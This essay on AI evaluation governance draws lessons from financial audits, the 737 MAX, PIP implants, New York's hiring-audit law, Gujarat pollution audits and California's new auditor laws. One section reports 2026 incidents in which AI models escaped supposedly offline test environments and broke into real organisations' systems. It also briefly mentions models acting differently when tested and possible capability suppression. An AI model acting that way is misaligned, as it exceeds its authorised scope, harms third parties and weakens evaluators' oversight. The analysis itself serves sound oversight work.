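Some facts will still depend on a written statement. AS 2805 gives the example of a company's plan to close a line of business, for which the auditor may have little evidence apart from what management says. What OpenAI's researchers knew about Codex-Max is similar. AS 2805 also lets auditors seek statements from other people, such as the person who keeps the board's minutes. An AI evaluator could likewise ask the person who ran the training to sign the statement about it.

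### Where it fails

Financial auditors can often get evidence from people outside the company. If a company says it has $10 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank. A training run usually has no equivalent outside source. A cloud provider might confirm how much computing power a developer used, but it probably couldn't say whether the developer had trained a model to hide its reasoning.

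Accountants also have detailed rules for what correct accounts look like. AI evaluators have no agreed rules for what counts as enough effort to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities, so two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether the result is misleading.

An AI model can also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. AS 1105 similarly warns that employees may follow a procedure more carefully while an auditor watches. An auditor can check records of the employees' past work, but a model that nobody has used yet may have no such records.

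The law also requires public companies to have an audit, and a regulator inspects the auditors, whereas AI developers have mostly chosen their evaluators and negotiated the terms. Copying the wording of AS 1105 into a voluntary agreement wouldn't give an evaluator the power to demand the training records.

Even the stronger financial system doesn't work especially well against fraud. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US securities regulator, the SEC, says that inspections consistently find auditors who aren't sceptical enough or don't respond adequately to warning signs. In some cases, auditors only asked questions when they should have run tests. So a rule against relying on the company's word helps, but someone has to check that auditors follow it.

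### Public bodies or private evaluators?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes to work out which AI audits governments should do themselves. They cover aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, the monitoring of risky financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, the power grid and government contractors. The online platform regime is European, and the other eight are American.

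Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in regimes that scored high on the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the difficulty of verifying a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information, and the concentration of the industry. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies and the plants' own staff both collect evidence, but public bodies judge it. Private parties do most of the auditing for radio devices, where there are too many products for a government to test and the potential harm is relatively low.

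Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from this. A policymaker first asks whether the audit is critical enough to need an independent auditor. They then ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Finally, they pick the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need "grey-box" or "white-box" access, meaning partial or full access to a model's inner workings. These tests can reveal how to misuse a model and are hard to standardise. The public body could work alongside experts it appoints and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most audits of governance and security, as well as "black-box" tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

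The main argument for private evaluators is flexibility. They can hire faster and expand when several companies release models in the same month, and competition gives them a reason to develop better tests. Their main weakness is that an auditor chosen and paid by a developer may go easy on it in the hope of being hired again. Having a government appoint the auditor would reduce that problem, though Stein and colleagues warn that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

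A public role on this scale would be expensive. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of audit staff, with up to a dozen people gathering evidence on a single threat. For medical devices, technical specialists make up more than 70% of the US regulator's audit teams.

The study is better evidence of what governments do than of what works. Stein and colleagues say they didn't measure whether the regimes were effective or establish what caused the differences between them. They assume a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics fit the risks. Some of their measures are also crude. They judge public concern by counting Google News results, and the rarity of a skill by salaries. Delegated checking has sometimes failed badly, even in industries with an active regulator.

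One of their findings suggests that who is best placed to check the data could change over time. In several of the regimes, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies kept their access to information, learned from it and wrote clearer guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work. If AI followed the same path, governments would do more of the checking now, while the methods are unsettled, and less later.

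### Which party should check which data

Who is best placed to check the data depends on the kind of data. The supplier can usually make the first check for honest mistakes at the lowest cost. Someone independent should make a second check when the supplier has a reason to deceive or the stakes are high.

| Input data | Best placed to check it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The developer first, then an evaluator with access to the developer's systems | The developer can check a version label at almost no cost. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers can't reliably detect a substitution. |
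| Statements about how the developer trained the model | An evaluator who can read training records, or a government body if the stakes are very high or the company refuses access | The developer has the most to gain from a false statement, and the evidence is inside the company. |
| Statements about what staff know or intend | The evaluator, through interviews and internal documents, after a senior person has signed the statement | Direct evidence is scarce. A named signatory has a reason to ask colleagues before signing. |
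| Items and answer keys in widely used benchmarks | The benchmark maker, with evaluators reading both passed and failed runs | One repair corrects the test for everyone, and evaluators see faults that the maker may miss. |
| Test items about weapons or serious cyberattacks | A government body, with experts it appoints | The items may be too dangerous to publish, so few outsiders can look for mistakes. |
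| Incident logs | An evaluator working inside the company, or a government body for the most serious risks | Reading a log doesn't reveal what is missing. Someone has to test whether the company's systems record incidents. |
| Other internal documents | The evaluator, by comparing them with interviews and a sample of original records | A written policy may differ from what staff do. |
| Human baselines | A different evaluator from the one that took the measurements | Another group can repeat the timings without the developer's help, and the original evaluator would be checking its own work. |

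## What happens when checking is delegated?

The party with a duty to check data often has somebody else do the checking, which is called delegated verification. This is hard to avoid in AI because few organisations have every skill an audit needs. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where one auditor lacks the expertise. But whoever delegates the checking usually receives a conclusion and sees little of the work behind it.

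Suppose a law requires a developer to have its model's hacking skills tested. The developer hires an evaluator, the evaluator hires a contractor to build a simulated company network, and the contractor gives the job to one of its engineers.

| Link | Who owes the duty | Who does the work | What comes back | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to evaluator | The developer, under the law | The evaluator | A report with a score | The individual runs, and any doubts the evaluator left out |
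| Evaluator to contractor | The evaluator, under its contract with the developer | The contractor | A statement such as "the network is isolated" | Whether anyone tested the isolation, and how |
| Contractor to engineer | The contractor, under its contract with the evaluator | The engineer | A finished network | Which settings the engineer checked and which they assumed |

Any doubt the engineer has about the network must pass through three handovers to reach the developer. If there is a 5% chance of losing it at each handover, the chance that it never arrives is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. At 20% per handover, the chance is about half.

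### Handing over the task but keeping the duty

An organisation that delegates a task can remain responsible for it. In EU product law, a "notified body" is an organisation that a national authority appoints to check whether products meet legal requirements. Under Article 33 of the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, notified bodies "take full responsibility" for the work of their subcontractors and subsidiaries. They may subcontract only if the provider of the AI system agrees. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 33*, notified bodies must also make sure that a subcontractor meets the same requirements as a notified body and inform the authority that appointed them.

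The rule is older than the AI Act. *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers lifts, has nearly identical wording. India's audit regulator took a similar position in August 2026 in guidance for accountants who use AI. According to Financial Express, it called the auditor's responsibility "non-delegable" and told firms not to rely on a vendor's claims about a tool's accuracy without evaluating the tool themselves.

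A notified body therefore can't escape its duty by blaming a subcontractor, which gives it a reason to choose subcontractors carefully. But Article 33 doesn't make the notified body responsible for false documents from the manufacturer, and it doesn't settle whether an injured person can claim damages. Its scope is also narrow, because the AI Act requires notified bodies only for some high-risk systems, and not for general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT.

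### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. Boeing pays its employees who do this work, but they act for the FAA when they check a design. Boeing had roughly 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS was first designed for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the plane's stabiliser about four times as far. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

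The FAA had incomplete knowledge of MCAS partly because Boeing employees deceived it. One FAA group decided how much training pilots needed, and Boeing wanted to avoid mandatory simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required them. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled this group. They knew by late 2016 that MCAS operated at low speeds but let the group keep believing that it didn't. The group left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and it was left out of the pilots' manuals too.

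These two pilots did not act for the FAA. But some Boeing employees who did act for it also failed to pass on important facts, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX. In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this and didn't report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

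Other information reached the FAA but went to the wrong people. A 2019 review by aviation authorities from several countries found that Boeing had described MCAS in fragments to disconnected groups within the FAA, which made it hard for anyone there to understand the whole system. More honesty from Boeing's staff wouldn't necessarily have fixed this.

Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it and assigns them advisers from its own staff. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work can face fines, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that retaliation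 was still possible, especially through decisions on pay and layoffs.

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion. The fine was $243.6 million, and the rest went to airlines and the victims' families. A jury acquitted the senior technical pilot in 2022. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal. In November 2025 the same judge dismissed the charge at the department's request, after Boeing agreed to a new settlement worth about $1.1 billion. Some of the families asked an appeals court to revive the case.

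### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, needed a notified body's approval to sell breast implants in the EU, and it used TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. PIP's documents described an approved medical silicone gel, but for years the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. Its staff hid the evidence before TÜV's inspectors arrived.

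TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. By the time French health inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

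PIP had gone bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV instead. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sought €40,000 in compensation after having her implants removed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do under the law on medical devices.

In February 2017, the EU court ruled in case C-219/15 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the law was meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a notified body had to compensate them.

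The ruling is reasonable if manufacturers are mostly honest, because it spares them the cost of a fraud investigation at every visit. It works less well against a manufacturer like PIP, because a certifier that never checks the purchasing records is unlikely to find the evidence that would require it to check them.

The German and French courts then reached different conclusions. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim, because the lower courts had found no warning signs that should have made TÜV look further. It didn't rule out such claims in general, and in a 2020 case brought by a health insurer it held that notified bodies could be liable to patients under German law. It sent that case back to a lower court in Nuremberg.

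In France, a commercial court in Toulon ruled in 2013 that TÜV had to pay compensation, but an appeal court overturned the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court revived the claims in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. An important issue in the litigation was that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made. Disputes about which women could claim, and how much, continued after the 2021 ruling.

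### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144 applies to employers in New York City that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a rule that an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The main measure for a tool that selects candidates is

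impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group.

The employer owes the duty, but the tool's vendor usually has the data and often arranges the audit. The city's rules let several employers rely on one audit that uses their pooled data. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own records, but one that hasn't can rely entirely on other employers' records.

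Pooling can conceal serious bias at a single employer. Suppose ten employers each use the same tool on 100 men and 100 women. At nine of them it selects half of each group, and at the tenth it selects 50 men and 20 women. Across all ten, it selects 50% of the men and 47% of the women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.94. The ratio at the tenth employer is 0.40, but that employer can comply with the law by publishing the 0.94, without anyone falsifying data.

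For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the industry disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law was vague about who qualified and which tools it covered, so auditors, vendors and employers largely decided both themselves. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they are good evidence of where the process fails, because many of the interviewees had done audits themselves.

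In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. This doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that has no duty under it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the city's law on automated hiring tools. The department had received two complaints about the tools in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department broadly accepted the comptroller's recommendations for more active enforcement.

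### The misconfigured AI tests of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, a security company that builds and runs hacking tests for several AI developers.

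In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which Irregular ran, was online. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and said that neither had known about the open connection. It acknowledged that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

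Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and would check its vendors more rigorously. This commitment to make fixes doesn't amount to accepting legal liability.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI models had also reached the internet during tests that were meant to be isolated, and that one had broken into a real website. OpenAI (2026) blamed this more directly on Irregular's testing environment, which it said was misconfigured. But it also promised to review its own approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on the scope of a test and sets expectations for isolation and monitoring.

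Meta's case became public in the same week. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a third party's security flaw during an evaluation. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems in May, during the same Irregular tests. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had worked with Irregular to change the testing process. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, told Bloomberg that the breaches showed how important it was to train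 powerful models to act responsibly. That puts some of the responsibility on the company that trains the model, in this case Google.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor, Irregular, says it unintentionally made internet access available in a few interactions with its environments. In the test it discusses most, its engineers had also chosen a fictional company name that matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps and attributes this one to "human oversight", apparently meaning that somebody missed it. It notes that customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. It now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with the customer.

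That plan suggests that the old process let each side assume something different. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not say in their accounts who was supposed to confirm, before the tests began, that the machines were offline. If Anthropic thought the check was Irregular's job and Irregular thought a connection was acceptable, each could have done what it believed it had agreed to do.

Reading a sample of the records afterwards would have been a poor substitute for testing the connection. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad ones. Trying to open an outside website from an affected machine would probably have revealed the problem within a minute.

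### The government's own test

The UK's AISI had a similar problem in a test it ran itself. According to OpenAI, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools. AISI told them which simulated networks they could attack, but gave no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said the missing instructions may have contributed.

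In this case nobody had misdescribed the connection. AISI had set up the environment, and its security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started. Anthropic's incidents began in April, and nobody noticed them until late July. Two cases don't prove that an organisation catches more when it does the work itself, and AISI's monitoring didn't prevent the events. Still, AISI didn't have to ask another company for the logs. OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, didn't hear about the problem until 3 August.

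### Who found out, and when

People outside these companies had to wait longer to find out. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. If Irregular's timeline is right, it already knew by then that Google was affected.

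The *Wall Street Journal* made Google's incidents public on about 18 September. Engadget reports that Google hadn't considered them worth disclosing, because they hadn't harmed the companies involved. Irregular said it had waited for its customers to comment publicly before publishing its own post, out of respect for their processes. A contractor has good reasons to protect its customers' secrets, but Irregular's approach let each customer decide when, or whether, the public heard about a fault in a shared testing environment.

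Irregular also said in its post that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Woodward, a professor quoted by The Record, thought that this was probably true but that its placement could mislead readers. Irregular's customers were the AI developers that had hired it, so the statement did not cover the organisations that the models broke into.

Nobody has settled who is legally responsible. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that an ordinary cybersecurity company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and regulatory action. He said such companies are expected to make sure their safeguards work (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). He was talking about Anthropic and OpenAI, so on his view hiring a contractor wouldn't necessarily excuse the developer.

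The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that an evaluator may discover months later that it set up a test wrongly, and that customers then need to know whether their own runs were affected. It proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt". Modelled on software releases, the receipt would record which version ran, with which settings, and who approved it. A receipt wouldn't have closed Irregular's connection, but it would have made it easier to work out which results to discard.

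### Checks that might have caught the errors

In several of these cases, a fairly easy check of the underlying facts would have exposed the error. TÜV could have compared PIP's gel purchases with the number of implants PIP made. An employer in New York can calculate the impact ratio from its own hiring records if enough candidates have stated their sex and race. Anthropic or Irregular could have tested the connection. The FAA had a harder task because it needed to know that MCAS had changed before it could ask the right questions. Requiring the manufacturer to disclose such changes, as Congress did in 2020, is a better remedy there than another inspection.

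The right remedy also depends on whether anyone meant to deceive. No one has suggested that Irregular did, and a written specification agreed by both companies would probably have prevented its misunderstanding with Anthropic. Better paperwork wouldn't have stopped PIP, because its documents already described the right gel. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, which makes it harder to remove evidence from the factory beforehand.

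Money plausibly explains some of the failures, since Boeing paid the FAA's representatives and PIP paid TÜV. Researchers in Gujarat, India, have tested what happens when a factory no longer chooses and pays its own pollution auditor. But payment doesn't explain the open connection at Irregular very well, because neither Irregular nor its customers had anything to gain from it. Changing who pays evaluators would not have fixed that mistake.

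The AI cases also differ from the others in their legal basis. The FAA, TÜV and New York's employers had duties under public law, so courts, legislators and auditors could compare their conduct with those duties. Anthropic and Irregular had a private arrangement, and outsiders can't tell from their accounts which of them had promised to check the connection. A rule like Article 33 would remove some of this uncertainty by making whoever signs the evaluation responsible for the contractor's setup. The signer would then have a strong reason to run its own test of the connection, even if the contractor had said the network was isolated.

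## Does accrediting evaluators make the data more reliable?

Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and independent. The legal name may be registration, licensing, designation or notification, and the scrutiny involved varies a lot. In every version the authority examines the evaluator, but the data still comes mostly from the developer. Accreditation can therefore improve the data only by changing what the evaluator does with it.

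Before a false piece of data can come to light, the evaluator needs access to evidence that would expose it, has to recognise the error, and then has to report it. Roughly,

chance that the error comes out = access × recognition × reporting,

where each term is the probability of that step if the earlier ones have happened. With invented figures of 50%, 80% and 50%, one error in five comes out. An exam that made recognition perfect would raise this only to 25%, while rules that raised reporting to 90% would raise it to 36%. If the evaluator has no access to the evidence, neither reform achieves anything.

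Competence mainly affects whether an evaluator recognizes problems in the data, and independence mainly affects whether it reports them. Inspection can improve both, because an evaluator that expects an authority to recheck its work has a reason to look carefully and report what it finds. None of the three gives an evaluator access to the developer's records.

### California's register of AI auditors

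On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that Mondaq (2026) describes as the first in any US state to regulate who may audit AI. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 adds a voluntary, more selective status.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with California's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a company follows its framework would probably count. METR's test of how long a task Codex-Max could complete probably wouldn't, because it measured the model rather than the company's controls. An earlier draft of SB 813, quoted in an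 analysis by the California State Assembly, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the enacted definition leaves them out.

To register, an auditor gives its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. There is no exam or minimum qualification. The law requires an auditor to assign people who together have the necessary skills, but the agency doesn't have to check this beforehand. The agency must also publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, which is appropriate because registration is weak evidence of competence.

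The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, though reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count. It also can't audit its own work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held a role at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

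People can still move easily in the other direction, from auditor to developer. An individual may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit, but may do so as soon as it ends. Earlier versions of the bill, also reproduced by CalMatters, would have barred the auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. An employee who hopes to work for a developer soon after auditing it has a reason to be lenient during the audit, even without discussing a job.

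### What the audit report must contain

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the audited company a signed and dated report. The report must set out the audit's scope, its results and the documentation behind them, whether the company followed its own safety protocols, and, where appropriate, suggested remedies for deficiencies. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor.

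That last requirement is the most useful one for anyone worried about input data. METR chose to disclose that it had taken OpenAI's assurances about Codex-Max on trust. In a covered audit, an auditor that couldn't see important training records would have to say so. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company and doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a customer or insurer might never learn that records were missing from the audit.

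AB 1405 does not specify who must verify what the audited company supplies. An auditor could arguably comply by accepting a written statement and identifying the missing evidence as a limitation. The law does require audits to follow widely recognised industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and such a standard could include a duty to verify. But few AI safety standards are detailed enough to determine how much checking is adequate.

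Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's rules on reports and independence if they follow their own professional standards, including the American accounting profession's attestation standards. The attestation standards, like the international one, require a practitioner to obtain enough evidence to support a conclusion. An accountant auditing an AI company may therefore have a clearer duty to test the company's data than an AI specialist doing the same job, although the specialist is more likely to understand the data.

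The agency learns about bad audits mainly from complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and an auditor can't stop its employees from doing so or retaliate against those who do. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, which would make a later investigation easier. But AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to inspect a sample of audits, so an auditor could go unexamined for years if no one complains.

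### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 lets the same agency designate an AI auditor as an "independent verification organization", or IVO. A company, university or nonprofit can apply. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. They must also include any documents the agency needs to verify the application's accuracy. California therefore plans to check the information evaluators give the state, but SB 813 has no similar rule for the information developers give evaluators.

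When it sets the criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the results.

This rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but even if every contract complied with SB 813, an evaluator hoping for repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. For example, an evaluator might earn $300,000 a year from one developer and expect to keep the work for five years, for a total of $1.5 million. If a critical report raised the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator $300,000 in expected income.

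Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has said that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate may be a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Refusing fees removes only part of the problem. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

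The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It has to consider failures to follow appropriate standards, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and material misrepresentations in audit reports. Material misrepresentation clearly covers an evaluator that lies, but whether it covers one that honestly repeats a developer's false statement is less clear. The agency could settle the question by making adequate verification one of its standards.

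Once designated, an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods, any changes in its governance or relevant funding, and any changes to its application. It doesn't have to submit its audits for review. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary, though an audit may help a developer in a lawsuit.

### The governor's deadlines and the November recommendations

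On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. Mondaq gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027 as the date for the register. The December date appears to be right, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) also gives it for the register and uses the May date only for the IVO criteria.

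| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for stronger laws | None | 16 November 2026 |
| Application rules and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Start of the ban on unregistered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The order also asked for advice on placing IVOs inside AI companies. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, another proposal would require verifying the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file under state law. That would come closer to checking the input data than anything in AB 1405 or SB 813.

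The recommendations, published on 18 November, call for the state to set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, CalMatters reports. The report suggests considering a system in which state officials assign auditors to companies.

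Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that evaluators would get full access to the people and information they need, and that the state would see their unredacted findings. Companies would have to prove they were complying. If a company couldn't, a court could stop it from developing its models further until it did.

Buck worried that a company could gain an advantage by leaving data out. Putting the burden of proof on the company would reduce that advantage. Missing records would count against the company, so it would have a reason to keep and produce them. This wouldn't stop a company from producing false records, but an evaluator with full access would have a better chance of noticing contradictions.

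None of the recommendations is law yet. Wiblin, writing before the legislature's return on 7 December, notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028. He also thinks there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every leading company in depth. Strict licensing could make that shortage worse at first, because it would exclude weak evaluators before better ones had replaced them.

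### What European notified bodies may demand

The EU's AI Act has stricter entry rules than AB 1405. Article 31 requires the notified bodies that check some high-risk AI systems to be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They can't design or market such systems, or offer consulting that would compromise their independence. They must have enough permanent technical, legal and scientific staff with relevant experience, and enough in-house skill to judge the work they subcontract.

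A notified body must also carry appropriate liability insurance unless a member state takes on the liability or does the assessments itself. Insurance may encourage care if the insurer asks how the body works before setting a premium, but it doesn't find errors directly.

The greatest difference from California's new laws is the notified body's right to see the data. Under the Annex VII assessment procedure, used mainly for biometric systems such as facial recognition, the notified body gets full access to the provider's training, validation and test datasets where relevant and necessary for its work. It can demand more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

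A notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking whether the system complies and has made a reasoned request. This protects trade secrets, but the body may not know that the other methods are inadequate until it has seen the model.

An evaluator with rights like these could inspect a frontier model's training data and rerun doubtful tests, but it would still need someone to tell it about internal incidents and what the staff knew. Evaluators may also fail to use their rights, as TÜV Rheinland did when it didn't examine PIP's purchasing records.

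Private certifiers have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify a company's system for managing AI.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Evidence from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, suggests that approving auditors isn't enough to make their data reliable. The state required certain factories with high pollution potential to have an environmental audit each year. Its pollution regulator approved the auditors, set qualifications for their teams and capped how many plants each could audit. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

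Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 into a treatment group for two years and left the other 240 under the existing system. In the treatment group, they made several changes:

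- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' pollution measurements. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

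Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. They therefore disclosed at most about one in eight violations.

Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator once the reports were accurate.

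Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period. They reported more honestly at the treatment factories than at the others, although they had the same training and regulatory approval at both. This is strong evidence that incompetence wasn't the main problem, since these auditors could produce accurate reports and did so when the arrangement rewarded it.

The treatment factories got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have caused most of the effect, or the auditors might have responded mainly to the back-checks. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state.

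### How far Gujarat's lesson applies to AI

In Gujarat the false data came from the auditors. They were supposed to measure the smoke themselves, and when they failed, they usually wrote down a number that suited the factory. In AI the greater worry is that the developer gives an honest evaluator false data. Paying METR from a central pool would have made it easier for METR to criticise OpenAI, but METR still wouldn't have known whether training had suppressed Codex-Max's capabilities.

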